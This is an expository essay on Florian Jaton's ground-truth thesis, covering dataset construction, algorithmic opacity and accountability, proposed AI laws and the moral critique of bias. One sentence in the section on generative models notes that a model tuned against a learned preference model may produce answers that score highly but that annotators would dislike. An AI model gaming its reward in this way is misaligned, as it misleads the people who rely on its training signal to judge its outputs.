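# Florian Jaton on algorithmic accountability, opacity and the critique of datasets

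## The ground-truth thesis and the laboratory study behind it

Florian Jaton is a sociologist of science and technology who studies how people make algorithms. Computer scientists usually define an algorithm as a step-by-step method that solves a problem by turning inputs into outputs. Their textbooks rarely discuss where the problem comes from or who decides what counts as solving it. In *The Constitution of Algorithms*, Jaton (2021) traced both questions to what practitioners call a *ground truth*, a dataset that pairs inputs with the outputs its makers count as correct. Developers use ground truths to build algorithms, evaluate them, or both.

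Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, illustrates the idea with WIDER FACE, a public collection of 32,203 photographs for face detection. One annotator drew boxes around the faces in each photograph, and two others checked them. As far as its developers can measure, a program trained on the collection succeeds when its boxes match the annotators'.

Jaton's ground-truth thesis is that the way people make such datasets strongly shapes the algorithms built and evaluated on them. The thesis is relevant to public debate about algorithms because critics mostly start from an algorithm's effects, for instance on a defendant or a hospital patient, and know little about how it was made. If Jaton is right, some of what troubles them results from choices that particular people made while assembling a dataset.

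Jaton holds a doctorate in social sciences from the University of Lausanne and has worked at the University of California, Irvine and the École des Mines in Paris. Sources differ on Jaton's current post. The Geneva Graduate Institute's undated profile, *Florian Jaton*, lists Jaton as a research associate at the institute's Tech Hub. *Ground truths and the epistemology of AI*, by Tempini, Savolainen and colleagues, the page for a 2026 conference panel that Jaton co-convenes, lists EPFL, the Swiss federal technology institute in Lausanne. Jaton also did the fieldwork at EPFL. The book's main text disguises it as a "European technical institute", but the acknowledgements thank the laboratory's director, Sabine Süsstrunk, by name.

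### Two and a half years in an image-processing laboratory

The book is what sociologists call a laboratory study. The researcher joins a laboratory for a long stretch, becomes more or less competent at its work, takes notes on what people do there, and leaves to write. Jaton chose this method partly because he distrusted the alternatives. Published papers present finished algorithms, and eminent computer scientists interviewed by sociologists tend to give tidy accounts of projects that worked.

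From November 2013 to March 2016, Jaton was a full member of a laboratory of ten to sixteen people, mostly doctoral students, who designed algorithms for processing digital photographs and tried to publish them at conferences. Jaton arrived with no training in computer science, took classes, learned to program, and had to present work at the weekly meetings. The stay yielded about a thousand pages of handwritten notes and twenty-five interviews, which Jaton found less useful than talk over coffee. The director also assigned Jaton to a project that the book describes. Working on it gave Jaton access to dull, unrecorded work, but it also meant that the main source for the account had a stake in the project's outcome.

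### The saliency project

The project concerned *saliency detection*, getting a computer to find the parts of a picture that attract a viewer's attention. Such a program could help crop or compress images. But viewers disagree about which parts those are. When Laurent Itti, Christof Koch and Ernst Niebur tried an early saliency algorithm on ordinary photographs in 1998, they conceded that they had no objective reference to score it against.

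Jaton recounts that Liu and colleagues got round this in 2007 by narrowing the question. They asked only for the one object in a picture that stands out, and kept only the 20,840 pictures, out of 130,099, that in their view had one. Three people drew a rectangle around the object in each picture, and the team kept the pictures where the three rectangles overlapped by more than 80 per cent, about 13,000 in all. Nine more people then drew rectangles on 5,000 of these, and the team treated the average of the nine as the right answer. People did agree on these pictures, partly because the team had discarded those on which they would have disagreed.

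A year later Wang and Li noticed that, because few objects are rectangular, an algorithm that traced an object's outline closely could score lower than one that returned a crude rectangle. They redrew 300 of the answers as outlines, so an algorithm's ranking could change even if its code stayed the same.

When Jaton first sat down with the project team in the laboratory's cafeteria in November 2013, researchers were comparing many algorithms on datasets of this kind. The team's three computer scientists, whom the book identifies only by initials, wanted a different kind of algorithm, one that would handle cluttered pictures, treat faces as salient, and grade importance, so that one face could matter more than another. No existing ground truth contained answers of that sort, so they had to make one before they could build or test the algorithm.

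By December the team had about 800 photographs, mostly from Flickr, and 632 of these included faces. They avoided pictures of well-known basketball players, because a viewer who recognised a player might look at that face for the wrong reason. They wanted exact outlines of the salient things, but expected crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) to trace them badly or be too expensive. So they asked the crowdworkers for rectangles and planned to trace the outlines themselves.

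The two accounts of what happened next differ. *Politicizing algorithms by other means* (Jaton and Vinck 2022) includes a dated field diary in which around 300 workers take part through the company ClickWorker, on a budget of around 1,000 euros. The book names a different company, ShortTask, puts the cost at about 950 US dollars and refers to "thirty workers' tasks". Although the sums roughly agree, the difference in head count matters a little because the graded importance values rest on the overlap between workers' judgments, which is less reliable with thirty people than with three hundred.

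Turning the rectangles into right answers took about a month. For each picture, the team overlaid the workers' rectangles to map how far the workers agreed, then applied a standard cut-off to keep the regions with the most agreement. Jaton and a first-year doctoral student then spent two weeks tracing the outlines of the faces and objects inside those regions. Each outlined face or object received the average weight of its region. The ground truth was complete in March 2014, and the team randomly selected 200 images to build the algorithm and kept the rest to evaluate it.

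Researchers in this field score a detector with two fractions. Suppose a ground truth contains 48 targets, and a detector finds 30 of them and raises 12 false alarms. Its *precision* is the share of its detections that are right, 30 out of 42, or about 0.71. Its *recall* is the share of the targets that it finds, 30 out of 48, or 0.625. Both measures require a prior list of the targets. The new algorithm clearly beat the published algorithms that the team tested against it on these measures. According to the diary in Jaton and Vinck, nobody on the team was surprised, since they had designed their algorithm for this ground truth and the others had been designed without it.

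The conference reviewers rejected the paper in June 2014. They found the mathematics sound, but all three objected that the team had compared its algorithm with competing ones only on the team's own new ground truth, when older public ones were available. The doctoral student who had traced the outlines thought the objection was misconceived, because the older datasets had hardly any faces in them and usually showed "a car or a bird" in the centre, so a test on them would have missed what the algorithm was for. Jaton's blunter explanation is that the algorithm would have performed worse than its competitors on the older ground truths.

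A year later the team submitted the same dataset and algorithm to a smaller conference. This time they presented the ground truth as the contribution and the algorithm as an example of how it could be used. The paper won a prize for best short paper.

The episode is Jaton's best evidence, but it is incomplete because the team never ran the test on the older datasets that the reviewers had rightly requested. The claim that the algorithm "would certainly have been outperformed" there is a plausible prediction, but the size of the loss is unknown. Jaton goes on to argue that two algorithms from ground truths with different targets are different, and that no score can rank them. This seems too quick. The test would not have settled which algorithm was better, but it would have measured how much the choice of ground truth had reduced performance on the older problem, which is close to testing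 the thesis itself.

### What the thesis asserts

Reduced to its premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how well it solves a given problem.
2. For many algorithms, a ground truth fixes what the problem is and which answers are right.
3. People construct ground truths, and could have constructed them differently.

It follows that the people who construct a ground truth help shape every algorithm that others build or rank on it. As Jaton writes, "to a certain extent, we get the algorithms of our ground truths". The history of saliency detection supports all three premises. Liu and colleagues decided that a picture has one salient object, and researchers competed on those terms for the next six years.

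A ground truth arguably shapes algorithms, but it does not determine them, because one ground truth supports many algorithms. Jaton reproduces a 2013 comparison of a dozen saliency algorithms that all worked on the problem as Liu and colleagues had framed it. The algorithms differed in accuracy and took anywhere from 0.002 to 40 seconds per image, differences that the ground truth does not account for.

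Besides ground-truthing, Jaton names two other activities that help produce algorithms. *Programming* is writing instructions that a computer can execute, and *formulating* is giving a relation in the data a mathematical form. In the saliency project, the team plotted values from its training images, thought the points resembled a bell-shaped Gaussian curve, and wrote the relation as a formula with four parameters. Another team might have fitted a different curve to the same points. Formulating can also influence the dataset, since a team that knows which mathematics it wants to use may collect data to suit it. In the book's glossary, Jaton therefore describes algorithms as products of ground-truthing, programming and formulating, but adds that one should not reduce them to these activities.

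In machine learning, the computer does much of the formulating. Jaton compares the four-parameter formula with the neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2012, which had sixty million parameters. They trained it on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that took Fei-Fei Li's team more than five years to build. Jaton argues that both the formula and the network approximate a relation between inputs and outputs that is already present in the ground truth. He tentatively suggests that machine learning automates formulating but requires more ground-truthing and more programming. If so, the thesis is stronger now than it was at the time of the saliency project, because getting from the labels to the finished algorithm involves fewer hand-made formulas.

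Jaton applies the thesis to "many" algorithms and declines to extend it to all. Other scholars' work on climate models, spam filters and high-frequency trading gives it some support, though the connection is looser than it looks. For example, the historian Paul Edwards wrote of "data images" in climate science, and Jaton assumes that these are more or less the same thing as ground truths. Some algorithms are clear exceptions. Nobody needs labelled examples to write a routine that sorts names alphabetically, or to check that it works. The textbooks that Jaton criticises for taking problems as given deal largely with routines of this kind, whose problems one can define in a line of mathematics.

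The empirical base is also narrow, as Jaton acknowledges. In the book's conclusion, Jaton contrasts "a small ethnographic report resulting from a PhD thesis" with an entire industry, and concedes that the report hardly covers how algorithms leave the laboratory, enter products and are maintained. Jaton partly fills this gap by showing that academic algorithms do reach products. Former members of the laboratory came back from companies to give talks, and in November 2015 one of them, by then at Instagram, presented a browsing system whose main components derived from a 2014 conference paper. But the book has no evidence on whether companies also make their ground truths as this laboratory did, with two people tracing outlines for a fortnight.

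### Learning without labels

Everything so far concerns *supervised* learning or its hand-made equivalent, in which developers work from inputs paired with right answers. In *unsupervised* learning, a program receives only the inputs and looks for regularities in them. Many researchers hope this will avoid the cost of labels and the influence of labelers' habits.

In the article on moralism, Jaton argues that unsupervised algorithms do not fully escape the need for ground truths. He cites four computer-vision papers from 2019, on estimating the pose of a hand, separating photographed objects into parts, translating images from one style into another, and tracking motion between video frames. All four present unsupervised algorithms but report scores on ground truths that other researchers had made earlier, because that is how authors in this field persuade readers that an algorithm works.

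Four papers from one field, which Jaton admits to having picked rather arbitrarily, are a small sample, but the practice is common and few computer scientists would dispute that. It is less clear how much the practice proves. A ground truth that developers use only for scoring does not set an algorithm's parameters. It affects which algorithms get published and which are dropped or adjusted, which is a weaker influence than it would have if used for training. Jaton's wording also implies that people supply the answers by hand, which is not always true. For the motion-tracking paper, the answers came largely from the software that had rendered an animated film and from laser scans taken from a moving car. People chose the film and the streets but did not judge each answer.

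Jaton's other example has no ground-truth dataset. Anja Bechmann and Geoffrey Bowker used an unsupervised method to sort text data from Facebook users into topics, and recorded what they had to do to get sensible results. They chose the number of topics, cleaned the data with some idea of what a meaningful cluster would look like, and then named and grouped the clusters by hand. They concluded that their "seemingly unsupervised model" had become "extremely supervised".

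Jaton covers cases like this by moving from the noun to a gerund. *Ground-truthing* is all the practical work by which people establish what will count as a correct result for an algorithm, whether or not that work produces a dataset. The wider term is useful because it includes decisions that the word "unsupervised" obscures, but it also makes the thesis somewhat weaker. One could test the claim that a specific dataset strongly shapes a specific algorithm and find it false, whereas people somewhere decide what counts as a good result for nearly any tool.

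### Generative models, human preferences and automatic checks

Generative AI systems, which produce text or images on request, learn mostly by *self-supervision*, in which developers hide part of the data and train the model to restore it. In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, a short essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Jaton nevertheless calls generative AI "thoroughly dependent on ground truths". He argues that developers still need output targets to evaluate self-supervised models, and that most working systems combine self-supervised with supervised parts. His example is an image generator, which he describes as combining a self-supervised diffusion algorithm with a supervised one that reduces noise.

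The example is weak. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that a computer has added to pictures, so no annotator supplies the answers. The captions would have been a better example. Image generators learn to follow written requests from pictures paired with text, and people wrote much of that text, though seldom as an answer key. The same goes for a language model that learns to predict the next word, where the right answer is whatever word the writer used. Developers' choice of texts matters a great deal, but it differs from deciding the correct output in each case. "Thoroughly" is therefore too strong for the first and largest stage of training.

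Later stages of training often use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Jaton mentions this as a possible exception but does not discuss it, so any extension of the thesis to reinforcement learning is not Jaton's own.

One common version relies on human preferences. Annotators see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model until it produces answers that the second one scores highly. The recorded choices are a ground truth, since they pair an input (two answers) with an output that counts as correct (the preferred one). Someone hired the annotators and wrote their instructions, and could have done both differently. The new element is the second model, through which people's judgments still shape the result, but indirectly and less reliably. It scores answers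 that no annotator ever saw, and the first model may learn to produce answers that score highly but that the annotators would not have liked.

In another version, a program checks the answers. For mathematics exercises with known solutions, the list of solutions is an ordinary ground truth. For programming tasks, the developers write tests. A test can reject good code or pass bad code, so choosing the tests is ground-truthing in Jaton's wide sense. Tempini and colleagues define ground-truth construction as producing datasets for training and evaluation, a definition that a checking program only partly fits.

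Formal proof is the hardest case for the thesis. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step by fixed logical rules, and nobody has to know the proof beforehand. People still choose which statements to set and how to translate them into the checker's language, so they could have posed a different problem, but the verdict on a given proof is fixed as long as the checker works properly. In the essay, Jaton holds that an algorithm creates little and mostly retrieves what people have "already" supplied and defined. That describes the saliency algorithm well, but not a system that finds a proof nobody had written down, because its developers supplied a standard of correctness but no answer.

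## Opacity and accountability: describing how algorithms are made

In the book's introduction and conclusion, Jaton argues that if the people who assemble a ground truth help shape the algorithms built on it, a description of their work should be useful to anyone who objects to the results. He first acknowledges the scholars who, since the late 1990s, have studied how computer systems affect people. In 1998 Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak showed that access to the web in the United States depended largely on race. A year later Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles found that search engines covered only a small part of the web. After the attacks of September 2001, scholars turned to surveillance, and Lucas Introna and David Wood warned that facial recognition systems could be biased despite their reputation for impartiality. Journalists took up the subject, and algorithms became a public concern.

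Jaton thinks this work was necessary but had a side effect. When researchers study only an algorithm's effects, it seems to arrive from nowhere and change people's lives. They leave out the people and equipment that keep it running, so it starts to look like an independent force. It also looks inscrutable, because nobody can say what it consists of beyond "mathematics" or "code", and people then take its inscrutability as further proof of its power. Malte Ziewitz, a scholar of science and technology, called this circular argument the *algorithmic drama*. Jaton objects to it mainly on practical grounds, because people who believe they face something powerful and unknowable do not know what changes to ask for.

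Jaton identifies this loop as a tendency but does not count how many studies fall into it. Jaton also suspects that the same belief kept sociologists out of computer science laboratories, since there is little point in watching programmers if everything important happens in their heads.

### The trapeze and the accident

Building on a distinction by the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss, Jaton uses the circus as an example of work that is better hidden. Spectators would enjoy a trapeze act less if they had watched the rigging and the months of training, and the performers do not want them to watch either. This invisibility is positive because it helps the act succeed.

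Suppose the act leads to an accident and people disagree about what went wrong. They need to know how the performers put the act together, which parts are essential and which the circus could change. The same hidden work has become *negatively* invisible, because the parties are arguing about its product but cannot negotiate over the work itself. Jaton treats public controversy as the sign of this change, and holds that it has happened with algorithms. An account of how developers work would let each side bargain "under their own colors", a phrase Jaton takes from the journalist Walter Lippmann. It would not bring agreement, since developers' needs and values may clash with other people's.

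The analogy is imperfect because investigators examine the act that went wrong after an accident, while Jaton examined a laboratory whose saliency detector, as far as anyone knows, had harmed nobody. People in a dispute over another algorithm can learn from his account what to ask, such as who chose the target and which cases the team threw out, but they have to get the answers from whoever made that algorithm.

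### Why a description is not neutral

Jaton does not present the book as a neutral report that all sides can accept. He draws on the sociologist Dorothy Smith, who wrote in 1974 about birth certificates. A certificate links a child to a name, a date, a place and two parents, and leaves out nearly everything the parents might want to remember. Because officials can file, copy and later consult the certificate, its version of the birth tends to prevail over the parents'. Jaton generalises this into "Dorothy Smith's law", by which every text establishes one version of reality at the expense of others. He applies the law to sociology too.

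This is why the book's title uses the word *constitution* rather than *construction*. Jaton wanted both senses of the word: the process by which something comes to be, and a document that asserts rights and that people can amend. Jaton calls the book an "insurgent document" because it opposes the usual picture of algorithms while describing them. Jaton does not conclude that objective knowledge is impossible, since an account can be partial and still faithful.

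Jaton sets three tests for an account of how algorithms are made. It must show what is crucial to the practitioners' work, reveal surprising connections that the evidence supports, and give people new points at which to intervene. These tests are sensible, but none requires the account to include the concerns of the people an algorithm affects. By Smith's law, the book has its own omissions. For instance, the crowdworkers appear mostly as the people who supplied the rectangles, and no one interviewed them about the job.

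### The missing confrontation

In their article, Jaton and Dominique Vinck develop the argument into a theory of why efforts to govern algorithms stall. They start from the philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour, who distinguished five ways an issue can be political.

- **New entities.** Scientists, engineers or others introduce something that changes common life, as Louis Pasteur did with microbes.
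- **Publics.** People whom the new thing affects, and whom existing institutions have failed, begin to form around it as an issue.
- **Confrontation.** The conflict becomes serious enough for people to divide into allies and adversaries and to fight over who has the right to decide.
- **Procedures.** Legislatures, courts and agencies manage the problem under rules that even the losers accept.
- **Habits.** The solution becomes routine, and people stop thinking of it as political at all.

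An issue can pass through these in any order. Latour's example is the shape of sea walls, which was an engineers' habit until Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. It then became a public issue and, when the government failed to protect its citizens, a question of sovereignty.

Jaton and Vinck argue that the politics of algorithms has skipped the confrontation. The textbook definition of an algorithm, as a method for turning inputs into outputs, is a habit in Latour's sense. Engineers produced many new entities that fit it, critics and journalists gathered a public, and lawmakers turned to procedures before anyone had settled who the adversaries were. Blaming "bias" does not identify an opponent, and blaming the large technology companies is awkward for people who use their products every day. Jaton and Vinck attribute the difficulty to the textbook definition, which contains too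 little detail to give people much to fight over.

Jaton and Vinck's remedy is to describe how algorithms are made. A diagram in their article first lists six things that the usual debate has to work with, including code, datasets and bias. After the field diary from the saliency project, the list grows to thirty-seven. The additions include several groups with possible grievances or interests. Crowdworkers earn little for judgments that may end up in rich companies' products. Doctoral students feel pressure to beat existing scores on problems they consider badly posed. Reviewers help maintain that pressure, and Google, Facebook and Microsoft sponsored the conference the team was aiming for. Jaton and Vinck suggest that alliances could form among people who did not know they had anything in common.

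This proposal is interesting but has thin support. The student who complains most about reviewers in the diary has just had a paper rejected. The interests of these groups also conflict. The same student remarks that some universities do their labelling in-house, which is not pretty to see, and that crowdsourcing at least keeps such labour out of sight, so the crowdworkers' invisibility was convenient for that student. The diary includes people who might object, but no evidence that any of them organised or wanted to.

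Confrontation was probably not missing either. Jaton's book mentions a British police plan to detect online hate crime, which the campaign group Big Brother Watch promised to fight, and a published algorithm for guessing people's sexuality from photographs, which an American gay and lesbian organisation condemned as dangerous. Both disputes had clear adversaries, who had identified each other without the help of a laboratory study. Describing how algorithms are made may widen such conflicts and make them better informed, but it does not follow that effective regulation has to wait for these descriptions.

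### Two laws and a prediction

Jaton and Vinck applied their theory to two proposed laws. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which three Democrats introduced in the US Congress in April 2019, would have required large companies to assess the impact of their "high-risk" automated decision systems. Jaton and Vinck objected that it relied on the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, which they thought too weak to force major settlements on such companies. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 banned a few uses and set requirements for high-risk systems, for example in courts, immigration and schools. They complained that lobbying had shaped the draft and that companies would mostly assess themselves. They considered the American bill too vague and the European draft too specific, and thought the two proposals had "little chance of drastically changing the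 situation".

The American bill has never passed. In September 2025 EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation that has backed the bill since 2019, reported that sponsors had "once again" introduced it. According to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), the Senate version went to the commerce committee in June 2025, and the House version followed in September with thirty-one sponsors, all Democrats. LegiScan lists both versions as pending in committee, and they will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. The prediction was correct, but the theory may explain little of the bill's failure, because a bill without Republican sponsors has poor prospects in a Congress that Republicans control, however well people understand algorithms.

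The 2021 European draft did not cover general-purpose models, but the act that became law in 2024 does. The Next Web reported in August 2026, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, that the Commission could now evaluate those models and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Jaton and Vinck did not foresee these substantial powers. Their criticism of the high-risk rules has held up better. The final act still lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules beyond their original date of August 2026. It is too early to say whether the act will "drastically"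 change what companies do, and the word is vague enough to leave room for dispute.

Jaton and Vinck also did not discuss a requirement in the American bill that suits their own programme. By the definition they quote, an impact assessment had to evaluate both a system and its "development process". The bill would thus have obliged companies to describe how they made their algorithms, though these descriptions would have come from an interested party. According to a summary by Rep. Yvette Clarke's office, the 2025 version still requires large companies to assess the systems they use and sell. Regulation of this sort could produce the descriptions that Jaton and Vinck want, so it need not wait until those descriptions exist.

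### Three kinds of opacity

How much a description helps depends on why an algorithm is opaque. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons: companies and states keep algorithms secret, most people cannot read code, and a trained model can be so complex that even experts with full access cannot follow how it reaches a result.

Describing ground-truthing helps most with opacity that comes from lack of expertise. Few people can read the saliency team's scripts, but anyone can understand that strangers drew rectangles on photographs and that two people then traced the outlines. It helps less with secrecy, because an observer needs access before they can describe anything. Public datasets are a partial exception because anyone can look through the pictures and labels, but these rarely show what the makers discarded or argued about.

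Describing how an algorithm was made does little to explain the complexity of the trained model. Knowing how Fei-Fei Li's team labelled ImageNet does not explain why a network with sixty million parameters misreads a particular photograph. This matters because much of the law and public debate is about particular decisions. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, points out that EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Someone refused a bank loan wants to know what in their application counted against them. An account of ground-truthing could instead explain why the bank's developers chose to predict missed payments, and whose repayment records they used. That information is useful to a regulator or a campaigner, but often less useful to the applicant.

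### An audit without a laboratory

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019), the best-known audit of a medical algorithm, challenges Jaton's view of studies of effects. It examined a commercial program that American health systems use to find patients who need extra care. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, compares 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, although the algorithm rated them as equally needy.

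The bias arose because the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its developers used as a stand-in for illness. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, because Black patients have less access to care. In a simulation that removed the gap in health between Black and white patients with the same score, the Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

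This strongly supports the ground-truth thesis. Someone had decided that a patient's recorded cost would count as the correct output, and the harm followed from that decision even though the algorithm predicted costs well. Obermeyer and colleagues warn against convenient "proxies for ground truth". They use the term slightly differently from Jaton, to mean the patient's actual health, for which cost is a poor substitute. In Jaton's usage, the dataset of patients paired with costs is itself the ground truth, because it defines what the algorithm has to get right. In both senses of the term, the problem was the choice of cost as the target.

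But the audit also supports the critics. The auditors found the flaw without spending two years among the developers, and studying the algorithm's effects made it less mysterious, contrary to what the algorithmic drama would suggest. An observer in the developers' office seems unlikely to have found the problem unaided, because cost looked like a reasonable target by some measures of accuracy, and only a comparison with medical records showed whom it disadvantaged.

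Jaton could fairly reply that the researchers were hardly working from outside, since they had the algorithm's inputs, its outputs and the objective it was built to meet. They call this a rare opportunity, and say that researchers without such access can document a disparity but usually have to guess at its cause. To find the cause, they needed access to the target and the data, but not to the developers. The audit could not establish why the developers chose cost, whether anyone objected, or what else they considered. A hospital can get a better algorithm without knowing these things, but a court or regulator deciding who was at fault probably needs to know them, and an account of the kind Jaton wants would give them information that no audit of the outputs can.

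### Who receives the account, and who can refuse it

A description also needs readers who will use it. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience, drawing on fieldwork on eight models in government and industry. One was the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions that anyone could inspect. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, and felt that openness had made people less inclined to challenge the results. Another, the British pensions model Pensim2, was reviewed by the US Congressional Budget Office, among others. The Office was well qualified because it used the same type of model, but for that reason it was unlikely to question whether the type was sound. Even a developer of Pensim2 admitted to having no idea how colleagues had arrived at some of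 its parameters.

Jaton's sort of account would be easier to read than an energy model's documentation, but there is no guarantee that anyone with a stake in the matter will read it. Johnson, adapting a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, treats accountability as a practice in which an actor owes an explanation to a forum, which can question the actor, pass judgment and impose consequences. The forum needs norms to judge by. When a bridge collapses, investigators can ask whether the manufacturer made a beam to standard and whether the builders installed it properly, because engineers have norms for both. Algorithm designers have few public norms for choosing a dataset or deciding when a model is accurate enough. From a description like Jaton's, a forum can learn that two people traced the outlines or that someone picked cost as the target, but not whether that was acceptable.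 In time, a collection of such descriptions might help people to write the norms.

Jaton's approach is hardest to apply to a company that refuses access. Jaton entered the laboratory because its director was open to work across disciplines and the institute was setting up a programme in digital humanities. A company accused of harm has strong reasons to keep a sociologist out. Descriptions are therefore least likely to come from places where algorithms are in dispute, which is where Jaton argues people need them. Johnson argues, however, that an actor cannot escape accountability just by denying that it owes an explanation, because repeated public demands can help create the obligation and legislators can later make it binding. That may take years, and in the meantime outsiders have to work with audits, leaks and lawsuits.

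Some AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators access to their internal work. This can be compared with Jaton's fieldwork, although Jaton does not make the comparison and the evaluators assess risks rather than study how people label data. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI described agreements with four organisations, including METR. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Also in November 2026, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help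 other developers to speed up. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement of evidence that only the evaluators and Anthropic had seen.

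## Bias and moral criticism: Jaton's alternative to moralism

An observer with full access to a developer's records would still need some way to judge the choices in them. Jaton addresses this problem in the 2021 article on moralism, and starts by agreeing with the critics. Jaton lists search engines that marginalise women, recommendation systems that favour violent and racist content, and crime predictions that depend more on skin colour than on criminal records. Such biases "must be fiercely criticized and combated", and Jaton thinks this takes both statistical work and universal principles such as fairness and equality. Jaton calls confident appeal to those principles *moralism*. Despite the word's negative connotations, Jaton considers moralism "crucial today", partly because it brings political feeling to a subject that people used to treat as purely technical.

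Jaton has two complaints about moral criticism of algorithms. The first is that statements of principle give developers a goal but no steps towards it. By 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues had counted 84 public and private initiatives that set out principles for AI, and Jaton thinks companies' enthusiasm for such statements can give policymakers an excuse not to regulate. The second complaint is that developers may not take the criticism seriously. Critics sometimes demand that they remove all bias from their algorithms, which Jaton compares to asking a tree to have no roots.

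The evidence for the second complaint is thin. Jaton writes of a "risk" of disbelief, but gives no example of a developer who dismissed a charge of racism because the word "bias" was technically wrong. Some computer scientists have taken such charges seriously enough to express them mathematically. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) describes training a model under the condition that its error rate is the same for two groups, such as women and men.

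The same work supports the complaint about procedures. Researchers have proposed many such conditions, and some conflict. One condition requires both the rate of false alarms and the rate of missed cases to be equal across groups, and another requires a given score to predict equally well for everyone. Except in rare cases, no model can meet both. A developer who sincerely believes in fairness still has to decide which condition matters more for bail, loans or medical care.

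### What Mitchell showed

Jaton's claim that bias is indispensable relies on a 1980 report by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. An invented example illustrates Mitchell's argument. Suppose a bank describes loan applicants by three yes-or-no facts, which makes eight possible kinds of applicant. The bank gives a program the right decision for five kinds, and the program must work out the other three. Each of the three could be a yes or a no, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules fit the five examples. For each unseen kind of applicant, four of these rules give yes and four give no.

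A program that favours none of the eight rules can only look up the five cases it already has. To handle any other case, it needs some basis for favouring one rule, for instance that simple rules are more likely to hold. Mitchell called any such basis a bias and concluded that a program without bias cannot generalise. Jaton puts it more strongly: "A bias-free ML algorithm is an oxymoron."

Jaton then calls ground-truth datasets a "striking illustration" of this necessity. This does not follow, because Mitchell's result is about what a program needs in addition to its labels. Mitchell's definition of bias, which Jaton quotes in a footnote, covers any basis for choosing a generalisation "other than strict consistency with the observed training instances", and in supervised learning the labels are part of those instances. If the bank changed one of its five decisions from yes to no, the program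 would have a different set of eight rules to choose from and would still need a preference. Later researchers used the word more broadly. Gordon and desJardins, for example, quoted Mitchell's definition and then extended it. A broader definition may cover labels, but Mitchell argued only that bias in the narrow sense is necessary.

Jaton also describes Mitchell's biases as "arbitrary". Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, point out that Mitchell's examples include factual knowledge of the subject and knowledge of where the data came from. Choosing a rule on those grounds is hardly arbitrary. They add that the argument shows bias only in a "very limited sense" and does not recommend any particular bias. In the bank's case, one of the eight rules gets all three unseen decisions wrong, and a program that favoured it would be worse than one that gave no answer.

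### Three meanings of one word

Much of the difficulty comes from using "bias" for three different things. *Inductive bias*, Mitchell's subject, is a preference for some rules over others that fit the same examples.

"Bias" can also mean the choices built into a ground truth. Hellström and colleagues propose the term "specification bias" for the choice of inputs and outputs, such as a bank's decision to predict "creditworthiness". They use "annotator bias" for the prejudices that people may bring to labeling.

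In public debate, bias usually means unjust treatment of people. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines algorithmic bias similarly, as discriminatory, unjust or otherwise unequal performance or outcomes related to attributes such as race and gender.

Increasing one kind of bias can reduce another. When developers require equal error rates for women and men, they narrow the choice of models, which increases inductive bias, in order to reduce unjust treatment. Understanding Mitchell therefore gives an engineer no reason to dismiss a complaint about discrimination. Jaton is right that nobody can build a learning algorithm free of inductive bias, but few people who protest against biased algorithms are asking for that.

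Jaton's main point does not depend on Mitchell. Before a program can learn from labeled examples, someone has to choose the problem, collect the data and decide what the labels will be. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, gives an example from 1989, when Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits. They thought the task had practical value, and took their images from mail at the post office in Buffalo, New York. They later noted that the network failed on some styles of writing missing from the training set. Sterkenburg argues that the need for assumptions does not by itself show that learning algorithms must contain moral or political values, as some philosophers infer, because a developer may adopt an assumption just because it is likely to be true. But Sterkenburg agrees that such values enter in practice, and treats the choice of problem and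 data as an obvious place where they do.

Hellström and colleagues provide perhaps the best argument for Jaton's emphasis on ground truths. Most fairness tests count a model's errors by comparing its outputs with the labels. If the labels are past lending decisions by prejudiced loan officers, a model that reproduces them perfectly makes no errors for any group and passes. Choosing a better rule cannot correct this. Someone has to question the labels, as the auditors did when they compared the hospital algorithm's cost target with patients' health.

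### Morality as shared hesitation

If developers cannot avoid these choices, it matters how they make them. In the tradition that Jaton associates with Immanuel Kant, an act is moral when it complies with a universal law. Jaton instead draws on the American pragmatist William James's idea of a *genuine option*. Jaton uses the term for a choice that must be made in the heat of the moment, cannot be undone, and leads to different possible futures. On this view, people act morally when they hesitate over such a choice and look into what depends on it.

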